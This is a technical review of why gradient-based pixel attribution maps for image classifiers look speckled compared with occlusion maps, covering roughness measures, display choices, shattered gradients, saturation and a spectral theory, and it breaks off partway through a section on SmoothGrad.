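# Noise in gradient-based pixel attributions compared with occlusion and other perturbation methods

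## Gradient maps, occlusion maps and what counts as noise

An attribution map is a picture of how strongly each pixel of an image influenced a classifier's decision. Computer vision researchers use these maps to check, for example, whether a network recognises a dog from the animal itself or from the lawn behind it. Two kinds of method are common. Gradient-based methods take the derivative of the network's output with respect to every pixel. Perturbation-based methods alter the image, most simply by covering a patch, and compare the outputs before and after. Even for the same decision by the same network, gradient maps tend to be speckled, with bright and dark pixels side by side, while maps made by covering patches tend to show a few soft blobs.

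Most people who work with gradient maps call the speckle in them "noise". That may not be the right word, and the literature uses it in at least three senses, so the definitions come first.

### The class score and its gradient

An image classifier computes a number, called the class score, for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. For an image x, S(x) is the score of the class in question, such as "gazelle". Most networks then convert the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, and some attribution work uses the probability instead of the score. The two can behave differently because a class's probability also rises when the scores of the other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* for optimising the raw score when they generated images typical of a class.

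They also set out the gradient map in the form that later work takes as its starting point. The argument begins with a linear classifier, S(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each weight in w is a reasonable measure of how important the corresponding pixel is. A deep network isn't linear. But close to one particular image x₀, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the score:

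S(x) ≈ w·x + b, with w = ∂S/∂x at x₀

A colour image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue) and so three derivatives per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three in absolute value:

M(i, j) = maxₖ |∂S/∂x(i, j, k)|

Here i and j are the pixel's row and column, and k is the colour channel. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute derivatives during training, gives all the derivatives in one backward pass, so the map takes very little computation.

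Implementations differ in small ways that affect how the map looks. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026), which compares several attribution methods, sums the absolute derivatives over the colour channels, whereas Simonyan and colleagues took the maximum. They also averaged the maps of ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image, so their published maps are a little smoother than a map from a single gradient.

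Each value in a gradient map is the rate at which the score changes when one pixel value changes by a tiny amount while the others stay fixed. This differs from the effect of removing the pixel. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution formulas, describes the standard failure, usually called saturation, in which the score is locally flat and a feature that can change the prediction substantially still has a derivative near zero.

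### The occlusion map

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether their network was finding the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square over the image and watched the output. As a general procedure:

1. Run the network on the intact image and note the class score.
2. Choose a patch size (say 32 × 32 pixels), a stride (how many pixels the patch moves at each step) and a baseline value (what fills the patch, such as grey).
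3. Place the patch in the top left corner, run the network again, and subtract the new score from the original one.
4. Move the patch by one stride and repeat, left to right and top to bottom, until it has visited the whole image.
5. Write each fall in the score at the position where the patch was. Where patches overlap, implementations commonly average.

In symbols, the occlusion score at position p is

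O(p) = S(x) − S(x with the baseline value in the patch at p)

For a 224 × 224 pixel image, a 32-pixel patch with a stride of 8 has 25 positions in each direction, which requires 625 runs of the network. A one-pixel patch with a stride of one requires 50,176 runs. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the correct class's remaining probability, so important regions have low values in their figures. The formula above reverses this, giving important regions high values.

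Their examples show how such a map can identify the parts of an image that a classification depends on. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the network switched to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the classifier's decision depended most on the wheel.

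Patch size, stride and baseline value all affect the result. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) covered parts of one image with grey squares of several sizes, and the map centred on the main subject only when the squares were large. The stride determines how many scores there are to draw, and software has to fill in the pixels between them. Baseline values vary widely. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) lists a variant that fills the patch with random pixels, and *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) mentions blacking out superpixels, which are irregular regions of similar colour. All of these fillings add something to the image. A grey square, for example, has edges that the network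 may react to. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022) makes the more general criticism that perturbation results hold for the exact pixels altered and the exact alteration, and needn't carry over to others.

Four other methods come up often. RISE runs the network on many randomly masked copies of the image and adds up the masks, weighting each by the class score of its copy. The Sobol method also masks many regions at once, and scores each region by its share of the variation in the output. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image, often black, to the real image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. Grad-CAM weights each feature map of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient, adds up the weighted maps, and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

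RISE and Sobol are perturbation-based, and Integrated Gradients is gradient-based. Grad-CAM is harder to classify because it uses gradients, but only those of the network's last layers. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) calls it a "gray-box" method, between "white-box" methods that use the network's full gradient and "black-box" methods that use only its outputs.

### Three things called noise

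The first is roughness within one map, where neighbouring pixels get very different values. It looks like speckle and is visible in a single map. Ancona and colleagues referred to it when they wrote, under a figure, that all the gradient-based maps showed "higher local variance" than the occlusion maps. They judged this by eye and gave no number.

An attribution method is unstable if its map changes a lot when the image changes imperceptibly and the prediction stays the same. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) compares maps in this way, using only nearby images on which the network's prediction agrees. This restriction is sensible because a map ought to change when the decision does. Typical stability scores measure the distance between the maps of an image and of a slightly noisy copy, so a lower score means a more stable method.

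*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), which proposed averaging gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, gives an early illustration of how gradients fluctuate. It plots the derivatives for a single pixel along a straight line between two images that people cannot tell apart. The network classifies every image on the line correctly, but the derivatives for red, green and blue swing widely, even as a fraction of the largest derivative anywhere in the image. Because the plot covers one pixel along one line, it shows that such fluctuation happens but not how common it is.

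The remaining sense of noise is irrelevance, where the map highlights pixels that the decision does not depend on. This is the most serious criticism and the hardest to check, because checking it requires knowing what the decision depends on, which is what the map was supposed to show. One way around the problem is to train the network on images in which some pixels are known to be uninformative. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), by Kim and colleagues, includes gradient maps from a network trained on partly covered images. If the same corner is blank in every training image, it can't help to tell the classes apart, so any highlighting there needs an explanation.

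These senses are logically independent. Suppose a network tells two fabrics apart by a fine checkerboard weave. An accurate map of that decision would be rough but stable and relevant. A uniform grey rectangle is completely smooth and stable but contains no information.

Much of the argument about gradient maps consists of inferring that scattered pixels are irrelevant because the map looks rough. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that these pixels might be central to the network's decision, and only conjectured that they came from "essentially meaningless" local variation in the derivatives. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the attribution method, though it smooths the noise away. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness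 Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, question whether it is noise at all, and argue that the rapid variation reflects a structural property of the network.

### Measuring roughness

Only roughness has simple arithmetic behind it. Here are two small maps that contain exactly the same sixteen numbers in different places:

```
smooth        speckled
0 1 2 3       0 3 1 2
0 1 2 3       2 1 3 0
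0 1 2 3       3 0 2 1
0 1 2 3       1 2 0 3
```

Any measure that depends only on the values, not their positions, gives the same result for both. The overall variance is 1.25 in each case, and entropy and sparsity scores also match, so a measure of speckle has to compare neighbouring values.

Local variance does this by averaging the variance inside a small window over all the window's positions. A 2 × 2 window has nine positions. In the smooth map, every window holds two copies of one number and two of the next, so the variance is always 0.25. In the speckled map, seven windows contain 0, 1, 2 and 3, with a variance of 1.25, and the other two have a variance of 1. The average is 10.75 / 9, or about 1.19.

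Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between horizontal and vertical neighbours. The smooth map has twelve horizontal pairs that differ by 1 and twelve vertical pairs that don't differ, so its total is 12, or 0.5 per pair. In the speckled map, the horizontal differences sum to 24 and the vertical ones to 20, for a total of 44, or about 1.83 per pair.

| Map | Local variance (2 × 2) | Total variation | Per pair |
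|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth ramp | 0.25 | 12 | 0.50 |
| Speckled | 1.19 | 44 | 1.83 |
| Sharp edge (every row 0 0 3 3) | 0.75 | 12 | 0.50 |

The last row shows that the two measures can disagree. A map with one clean edge has the same total variation as the ramp, because total variation adds up the sizes of the changes in value, whether they happen gradually or in one jump. The edge map's local variance, however, is three times as high. Someone who wants to avoid penalising crisp object outlines would therefore prefer total variation.

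Both measures depend on the scale of the values. Multiplying every value in a map by ten increases its total variation tenfold, but the picture looks the same once rescaled for display. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) therefore normalises each map before computing total variation. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) averages the differences between neighbouring pixels, then repeats the calculation on successively blurred and shrunken copies until the map is smaller than 30 × 30. Speckle present only at the finest scale should disappear in the first few steps.

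In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) estimate noise with a method from photography. It passes a 3 × 3 filter over the map, with rows (1, −2, 1), (−2, 4, −2) and (1, −2, 1), then squares the responses, averages them and divides by 36. The filter gives zero on any flat area or even slope, so gradual change doesn't count as noise. On the grids above, the estimate is 0 for the ramp and about 1.89 for the speckled map.

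Myana and colleagues suggest using the estimated noise within a map as a proxy for stability, because measuring stability directly takes dozens of maps per image. Their results only partly support this. They tested six classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and included two variants of Integrated Gradients. These were IDGI, which weights each step of the path by squared gradients, and Blur IG, whose path runs through blurred versions of the image. IDGI's maps had less internal noise than Blur IG's on all six networks. They also changed less when the image changed slightly, if the change in the map was measured in absolute units. Relative to the size of the map's values, however, they changed more than Blur IG's on all six (18.7 against 12.5 on the ResNet101 network). The noise estimate and the absolute stability score both shrink when a method produces small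 values, which probably explains some of the agreement between them.

The remaining two measures use the Fourier transform, which rewrites a map as a sum of waves. Low frequencies are broad changes across the image, and high frequencies are changes over a few pixels. Muzellec and colleagues compute the strength of the waves in each map, then average over 1,000 images and over all directions to get one strength for each frequency. They fit a straight line to the curve of strength against frequency and report its slope. A steep downward slope means that the fine waves are weak and the maps are smooth, while a slope close to zero means that the maps contain a lot of fine detail. Because the slope is negative, "lower" is ambiguous, so "steep" and "flat" are safer terms.

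Expected frequency, from Mehrpanah and colleagues, summarises the same kind of curve as a weighted average. They square the strengths to get the power at each frequency, S(ω), scale the powers so that they sum to one, and compute

EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

A lower expected frequency means a smoother map. For example, if a map has 90% of its power at 2 cycles per image and 10% at 50, its expected frequency is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8 cycles per image. If the power were split equally, it would be 26.

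Before the transform they replace the values in the map with normalised ranks, which removes the problem of scale and keeps a few very large derivatives from dominating the result. But when a map's background is almost zero everywhere, ranking turns tiny differences among the background pixels into large ones, so the measure can count speckle that no viewer would notice.

"Frequency" has another meaning in this literature. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) analyses how quickly the network's output oscillates as a single pixel's value changes. This frequency is measured over pixel brightness, whereas the slope and the expected frequency describe changes across the image.

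### Display choices

Displaying an attribution map as an image involves several choices, and some of them can add or remove visible speckle without changing the network.

Many authors discard the signs of derivatives by taking absolute values. Two neighbouring pixels with derivatives of +2 and −2 then look identical, although their derivatives differ by 4. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, and guessed that this is because the sign depends on context, such as whether a ball is dark on a bright background or bright on a dark one. They thought the sign was informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. Ancona and colleagues left absolute-value maps out of their comparison because these can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. However, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour prove that the sign in Integrated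 Gradients can depend on how far the perturbation reaches, so it is not entirely trustworthy.

Clipping, by contrast, makes speckle more visible. A few pixels usually have far larger derivatives than the rest, and if they set the brightness scale, the map may be almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues recommend capping values at the 99th percentile. If the largest value is 100, the 99th percentile is 10 and the background speckle is around 2, the cap raises the speckle from about 2% to about 20% of full brightness. In a 224 × 224 image, it also gives about 500 pixels the same maximum value, which hides the differences between them. Clipping also affects roughness measures if they are computed on the clipped map, as total variation is in the SmoothTaylor work.

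Some of the smoothness in coarse attribution maps comes from enlarging them for display. Software stretches an occlusion map with 25 × 25 scores, or a Grad-CAM map from a coarse layer, to the size of the photograph and interpolates between the scores, which produces gradual transitions.

Multiplying the map by the input image is the most disputed of these choices. It tends to give sharper pictures, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that the sharpness may come from the image itself, since a black and white edge there can produce an edge in the product even if the gradient map has none. Pixels with the value zero are also zero in the product, so if zero stands for black, the product will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly finds the ball.

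Ancona and colleagues defend multiplying the gradient by the input because it changes what the map measures. They use a linear model of an investor's capital, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the total in the second investment. But if the investor has put 1,000 dollars into the first and 50 into the second, the first contributes more, 1,050 against 500. The derivative describes the effect of small changes around the present state, while the product describes contributions relative to a baseline of zero. In this model the products sum exactly to the difference between the output and its value at the baseline, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that for the plain product of gradient and input this holds only in the linear case.

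Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. This difference carries the photograph's own edges into the map. If the map's speckle differs from that of a plain gradient map, the cause could therefore be either the averaging or the multiplication.

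## Why a gradient varies between neighbouring pixels and an occlusion score does not

An occlusion score has the same form as Integrated Gradients summed over every pixel in the patch, although its definition contains no derivative. In a simple linear model, all of the smoothness of the occlusion scores comes from that sum.

### The occlusion score as an averaged gradient

Let x be the original image and x′ the same image with the baseline value in a patch P. Now fade the patch in gradually. At stage t the image is

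x(t) = x + t(x′ − x)

so the patch is invisible at t = 0, half transparent at t = 0.5 and opaque at t = 1. Only the pixels in the patch change along the way. By the chain rule, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum, over those pixels, of the derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ times x′ᵢ − xᵢ, which is how fast pixel i is changing. Integrating from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the whole change in the score, and reversing the sign gives the fall:

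O(P) = S(x) − S(x′) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ḡᵢ, summed over the pixels i in P

where ḡᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ(x(t)) dt

The term ḡᵢ is the average of pixel i's derivative as the patch fades in. For colour images, the sum also runs over the three channels. Ancona and colleagues give this formula for a single pixel, and summing over pixels extends it to a larger patch. The formula is exact even for networks whose derivatives jump, because the score itself is continuous.

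An occlusion score therefore averages derivatives over both the size of the change and the pixels in the patch. Each value in a gradient map is the derivative for one pixel at t = 0, so it involves neither kind of averaging.

A single unit shows the effect of averaging the derivative over the size of the change. Most image classifiers of the last decade contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a unit with the output max(0, x − 10). Its derivative is 0 at x = 9.9 and 1 at x = 10.1. Multiplying the derivative by the input makes the jump larger, from 0 to 10.1. If x is instead set to zero, the output falls by 0 from x = 9.9 and by 0.1 from x = 10.1, because the derivative is 1 along only about a hundredth of the way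 from 10.1 to zero.

Occlusion patches at neighbouring positions cover mostly the same pixels. If a 15 × 15 patch moves one pixel to the right, it uncovers one column of 15 pixels and covers another. In a 224 × 224 image, the two occluded images therefore differ in 30 of 50,176 pixels, and a network that reacts moderately to small changes will give them similar scores. Each occlusion score is the difference between S(x) and one of these scores, so the two occlusion scores are also similar. Two neighbouring derivatives have no such overlap, since each describes a change to a different pixel.

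By this argument, smooth occlusion maps are likely but not guaranteed. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of attribution methods, illustrates how a network's output can change dramatically between two images with no meaningful visual difference. If the 30 pixels affected the output that much, neighbouring occlusion scores would differ too.

### A worked example with a 15 × 15 patch

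Suppose the class score is linear, S(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, so the gradient map is the map of the weights. Let each weight be the sum of a smooth part mᵢ and independent random noise with mean zero and variance v. Suppose also that every pixel differs from the baseline by the same amount d, as in a plain region of the image. Dividing the occlusion score of a 225-pixel patch by 225d then gives the mean weight in the patch, in the same units as the gradient map.

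In the gradient map, the noise in each value has variance v. Two neighbours have independent noise, so the noise in their difference has variance v + v = 2v.

The patch mean averages 225 independent noise terms, which reduces the variance to v/225. If neighbouring patches had no pixels in common, their difference would have variance 2v/225. But they share 14 of their 15 columns, or 210 pixels, and these cancel. Only the 15 pixels leaving the patch and the 15 entering it contribute, each divided by 225:

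variance of the difference = 30v / 225² = 2v / 3375

This is 3,375 times smaller than the value for the gradient map. For a square patch k pixels wide that moves one pixel at a time, the result is 2v/k³.

| Patch | Variance of one value | Variance of the difference between neighbours | Second variance divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | v | 2v | 2 |
| 5 × 5 | v/25 | 2v/125 | 0.40 |
| 15 × 15 | v/225 | 2v/3375 | 0.13 |
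| 31 × 31 | v/961 | 2v/29791 | 0.06 |

For example, suppose the smooth part is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and the noise is Gaussian with v = 4 (a standard deviation of 2). Almost a third of the pixels on the object then have negative weights, and the object is hard to see in the gradient map. The patch mean on the object has an expected value of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.13, so it is practically never negative.

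Without the division by 225d, the differences between neighbouring occlusion scores have a variance of 30vd², compared with 2vd² in a map of gradient times the difference from the baseline. But the smooth part is also 225 times larger, and how noisy a picture looks depends on the size of these differences relative to the smooth part.

The last column of the table is relevant when a map contains only noise. Software rescales maps for display, which stretches the small variation in the patch means to the full brightness range. After rescaling, the variance of the difference between neighbours is only 15 times smaller than in the gradient map, and neighbouring values have a correlation of 14/15. Random weights alone therefore produce soft blobs, so smoothness in an occlusion map is poor evidence that the highlighted regions matter.

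The size of the reduction also depends on the noise being independent between pixels. If the noise were identical within blocks of 3 × 3 pixels, a patch aligned with the blocks would average only 25 independent values, and the variance of that average would be v/25. The difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ also varies across a real photograph. Pixels close to the baseline value contribute little to the occlusion score, so the effective number of pixels in the average is less than 225.

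### The cost in resolution

The same averaging spreads out small features. If a single pixel has a large weight and its neighbours have none, the occlusion map shows a uniform 15 × 15 square, because every patch that covers the pixel gets the same score. A sharp boundary between relevant and irrelevant pixels becomes a ramp 15 pixels wide, about 7% of the width of a 224-pixel image. Moving the patch one pixel at a time produces more scores but doesn't narrow the ramp.

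*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* compares maps for VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers, on five photographs. The occlusion maps, made with 32 × 32 patches, indicated relevant regions rather than relevant pixels. The Integrated Gradients maps were very fine and mixed a lot of evidence for the class with a lot against it. The review's comparison is visual, but the arithmetic also implies that the occlusion maps should be coarse.

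Blurring the gradient map doesn't always give the same result as occlusion, because occlusion multiplies each averaged derivative by the pixel's difference from the baseline before adding. For example, the earlier classifier that recognises a fabric by its checkerboard weave has weights that alternate between +1 and −1, so they almost cancel in the mean of a 15 × 15 patch. But in a photograph of the fabric, the light and dark threads also alternate, differing from the mid-grey baseline by +d and −d. If the two patterns line up, every product is +d, and the occlusion score is 225d wherever the patch lies inside the fabric. The occlusion map correctly shows that the fabric matters, but it doesn't show the weave, which is the only thing the classifier detects.

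### One-pixel patches

Shrinking the patch to a single pixel removes the average over pixels and keeps the average over the size of the change. Ancona and colleagues call this method Occlusion-1. It sets one pixel at a time to zero, and their formula for it is

Oᵢ = xᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ dα, with pixel i at αxᵢ and all other pixels unchanged

In the linear example, the derivative is the same at every α, so the formula reduces to wᵢxᵢ. If every pixel is at distance d from zero, the variance of the difference between neighbours is 2vd², the same as for gradient times input, so the advantage of the 15 × 15 patch disappears. More generally, Ancona and colleagues prove that Occlusion-1, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and two other methods they study give identical attributions when the network behaves linearly.

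Altering the image instead of differentiating doesn't by itself make a map smooth. Most of the smoothness comes from covering a patch of pixels together, which fits the figure in which only large grey squares produced a map centred on the main subject. Integrated Gradients also supports this. It averages over a much larger change than Occlusion-1, from the whole baseline image to the whole photograph, but it doesn't add up neighbouring pixels, and its maps remain finely speckled.

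In a nonlinear network, the occlusion score of a patch isn't the sum of the Occlusion-1 scores inside it, which are measured by removing one pixel at a time, because the patch score also includes interactions among the pixels. Ancona and colleagues tested how well such sums predict the effect of removing several pixels together. They drew a hundred random sets of n pixels from each image, added up the attributions in each set, and correlated the totals with the actual changes in the network's output score. Occlusion-1 is perfect for n = 1 by construction, but its correlation fell steadily as n grew in every experiment.

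### Why the derivative fluctuates

The linear example assumed that the weights were noisy. Several features of real networks make derivatives vary, and it helps to separate variation between pixels from variation between images.

Differentiation magnifies fine variation. If a score depends on one pixel's brightness x as S = sin(x) + 0.01·sin(100x), the second term is a ripple that never changes the score by more than 0.01. In the derivative, cos(x) + cos(100x), the ripple is as large as the main trend. When x moves from 0 to 0.03, the derivative drops from 2 to almost 0. Yet when an occlusion moves x from 1 to 0, the score falls by 0.836 with the ripple and 0.841 without it. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour prove more generally that taking the gradient amplifies high-frequency components of the network's output, with frequency measured over pixel brightness.

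ReLUs give the gradient a lot of fine variation. Each one is either active, with a derivative of 1, or inactive, with a derivative of 0. Within a zone of images where no unit switches on or off, the network is exactly linear and its gradient is constant. In the worst case, the number of these zones grows exponentially with the depth of the network. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* points out that averaging gradients therefore helps only if the samples reach other zones. An occlusion changes pixels by large amounts, so it typically crosses many zones.

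The switching of units explains why a gradient changes when the image changes, but it doesn't directly explain why two neighbouring pixels of the same image have different derivatives. Even a linear filter can cause that difference. A first-layer filter that detects vertical edges might subtract the left pixel from the right one, and if its output raises the score, the two pixels get derivatives of opposite sign. Every pixel receives contributions from many such filters at overlapping positions, and nothing forces the totals for neighbouring pixels to be similar. Max-pooling, which takes the maximum of neighbouring values, adds further differences. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) credits earlier work with finding that max-pooling and striding are the main causes of high-frequency artefacts in gradients.

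### Shattered gradients

Depth makes gradients at different inputs less alike. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, first showed this with networks that take a single number as input. They gave each hidden layer 200 ReLUs with random weights and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually, like a random walk, because moving the input switches units one after another and each switch adds or removes one unit's contribution to the derivative. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before.

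They explain this by writing the derivative of a ReLU network as a sum over all paths from the input to the output. A path contributes the product of its weights if every unit on it is active, and zero otherwise. Suppose each input activates half the units in every layer, and a quarter of the units in every layer are active for both of two inputs. At each layer, a path that is active for one input then has a one in two chance of staying active for the other, so after L layers the two inputs share 1/2ᴸ of their active paths. Because the weights are random with mean zero, different paths are uncorrelated, and the correlation between the two gradients is also 1/2ᴸ, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

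Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this loss of correlation considerably. When they are combined with batch normalisation, which rescales the activations, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L in a network of L layers. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's contribution is also scaled down to a tenth. A plain network of the same depth has a correlation indistinguishable from zero.

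These theorems cover untrained, fully connected networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training and left its effect on training as an open problem. They also measured gradients in convolutional networks of up to 50 layers on small photographs from CIFAR-10. Similarities among the gradients for different photographs disappeared quickly with depth in plain networks, but were still visible at 50 layers in networks with skip connections.

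*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* shows consecutive video frames of a weightlifter to a trained VGG-16, and the gradient of the "barbell" output changes much faster than the output. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) moves a handwritten "2" from left to right across the input of a trained network, and the score varies relatively little while the attributions vary strongly. The object moves in both cases, so some change in the attributions is appropriate. The illustrations are therefore suggestive but don't isolate the effect of shattering.

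The shattered gradients result, which many accounts of noisy gradient maps cite, concerns the same derivative at different inputs. It doesn't compare derivatives at adjacent pixels. Balduzzi and colleagues write that gradients lose their "spatial structure", but the space in their simplest example is the line of input values, not positions in a picture.

Instability between images and roughness within one map can each occur without the other. If a network first replaces every 16 × 16 block of the image with its average brightness and then applies many ReLU layers, all 256 pixels in a block have the same derivative. Every gradient map then consists of flat squares, but the maps for two different images may be uncorrelated. Conversely, a linear classifier with random weights has a speckled gradient map that is identical for every image. Shattering mainly explains instability, so roughness within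 one map needs an additional argument.

### Saturation

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate saturation with two inputs, i₁ and i₂, and an output that equals their sum until the sum reaches 1 and then stays at 1. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and both derivatives are zero.

One-pixel occlusion fails here too. Setting i₁ to zero leaves i₂ = 1, so the output is still 1 and the occlusion score of i₁ is zero, and the same is true of i₂. A patch that covers both inputs succeeds, with a score of 1, because the output drops from 1 to 0. The path formula explains this score. As both inputs fade together from 1 to 0, their derivatives are 0 for the first half of the way and 1 for the second half, so each averages 0.5 and the two add up to 1.

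In photographs, many pixels provide the same evidence. Ancona and colleagues found an example of such redundancy in a network trained on handwritten digits. Integrated Gradients highlighted the empty middle of a zero, while Occlusion-1 did not and gave a more scattered map. The researchers then removed pixels in the order given by each map. At first, removing the pixels that Occlusion-1 ranked highest changed the score faster, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. They interpret this to mean that each pixel in the middle matters little individually but that removing several together lowers the score.

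Saturation can make existing speckle more prominent, although it doesn't create speckle itself. If the pixels that provide the strongest evidence have tiny derivatives, they no longer dominate the brightness scale, so minor derivatives elsewhere in the image look important.

### From sharp transitions to a speckled map

A theorem by Mehrpanah and colleagues, in their work on the complexity-faithfulness trade-off, addresses the missing argument from sudden changes in the network's output to rapid variation across the image. It relates two power spectra. The spectrum of the gradient map measures how much the map varies over short distances in the image. The spectrum of the network's output, taken as a function of pixel brightness, measures how abruptly the output responds to changes in brightness. According to the theorem, for images in which neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, the high-frequency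 end of the gradient map's spectrum follows that of the network's spectrum. A network whose output changes more abruptly would then have gradient maps with more fine detail.

The proof has four main steps:

1. Replace the trained network by a weighted sum of similarities between the image and each training image, f(x) = Σ αⱼ k(x, xⱼ). The function k is called a kernel. Earlier theory suggests that ReLU networks behave like the Laplace kernel, exp(−|x − xⱼ|), which has a pointed peak where the two inputs coincide.
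2. Keep only one training image. Along a line across the picture, treat the brightness of that image and of the image to be explained as two continuous curves.
3. Assume that the curves cross at some position τ*. Because brightness varies gradually, the gap between them close to the crossing is approximately a straight line, Δ(τ) ≈ a(τ − τ*).
4. Moving across the picture near τ* is then equivalent to moving the brightness difference through the kernel's peak, apart from the scale factor a. The power of the gradient map at a high frequency ω is therefore proportional to ω²·|k̂(ω)|², where k̂ is the Fourier transform of the kernel.

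With the Laplace kernel, the slope is +1 just before the peak and −1 just after it, so the gradient map jumps there. The power of a jump declines only as 1/ω² with frequency ω. A Gaussian kernel, exp(−Δ²), has a rounded top, so its slope passes smoothly through zero and the high-frequency power declines far more quickly. Mehrpanah and colleagues also argue that smoothing the ReLU produces a smoother kernel, a prediction that experiments can check.

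If the theorem applies to real classifiers, speckle in a gradient map accurately shows how the network responds to small changes. But the proof relies on strong simplifications. A single crossing produces an edge in the gradient map, not a scatter of bright and dark pixels. Many training images would produce many crossings, and Mehrpanah and colleagues note that these multiply the power without changing its rate of decline. The theorem is about that rate, so it doesn't predict how much speckle a map contains.

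Another difficulty is that the proof applies the kernel to the brightness difference at one position at a time. If the Laplace kernel instead uses the Euclidean distance between whole images, the derivative for pixel i is proportional to the difference between the two images at that pixel. Unless the images are identical everywhere, this derivative passes smoothly through zero at a crossing, without the jump the proof depends on. The proof needs a kernel with a sharp peak in each pixel separately. The theorem is therefore better seen as a model of how abrupt responses could produce rough maps than as a derivation for actual networks.

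Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They treat the image as continuous although it consists of pixels. They assume that brightness varies gradually, but in real photographs it changes abruptly at object outlines. They also assume, without proof, that the features a network learns vary as gradually across the image as the photographs do. The result does not cover low frequencies, and the kernel approximation can give a misleading picture of the effect of depth. The theory may also fail for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. When they trained two versions of such a model from scratch, the ReLU version had slightly smoother gradient maps than the version with GELU, a rounded alternative to ReLU, although the theory predicts the opposite.

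## What averaging and filtering remove

Occlusion and SmoothGrad both average derivatives and tend to produce smoother maps, but they remove different things. An occlusion score averages over the pixels in a patch, while SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the whole image.

### The SmoothGrad procedure

1. Choose a noise level σ and a number of copies n.
2. For every pixel value, draw a random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Add these numbers to the image.
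3. Compute the gradient map of the noisy copy, for the same class as before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are n maps, then average them pixel by pixel.

In symbols, with each εₖ a fresh set of random numbers,

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇S(x + εₖ)

Smilkov and colleagues expressed σ as a share of the range of pixel values, so for values from 0 to 255, 10% noise has a standard deviation of 25.5, which is plainly visible. In 2017 they found that 10% to 20% noise removed much of the speckle while keeping the structure of the image, and that maps changed little beyond 50 copies. They chose these settings by eye, mostly on one network, and noted that the best noise level depends on the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still used 10% noise and 50 copies in 2025.

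SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies that lie far from the original image. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If noise changes each value by about a tenth of the pixel range, the noisy copy lies about 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39 pixel ranges from the original in Euclidean distance. Nearly all copies lie close to that distance, so the average includes very few points near the image. SmoothGrad also doesn't check whether the network still predicts the same class on the noisy copies.

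### The gradient of a blurred score

As n grows, SmoothGrad approaches the exact gradient of a different function. Let S_σ(x) be the average of the score over all noisy copies of x. Because differentiating and averaging can trade places,

E[∇S(x + ε)] = ∇E[S(x + ε)] = ∇S_σ(x)

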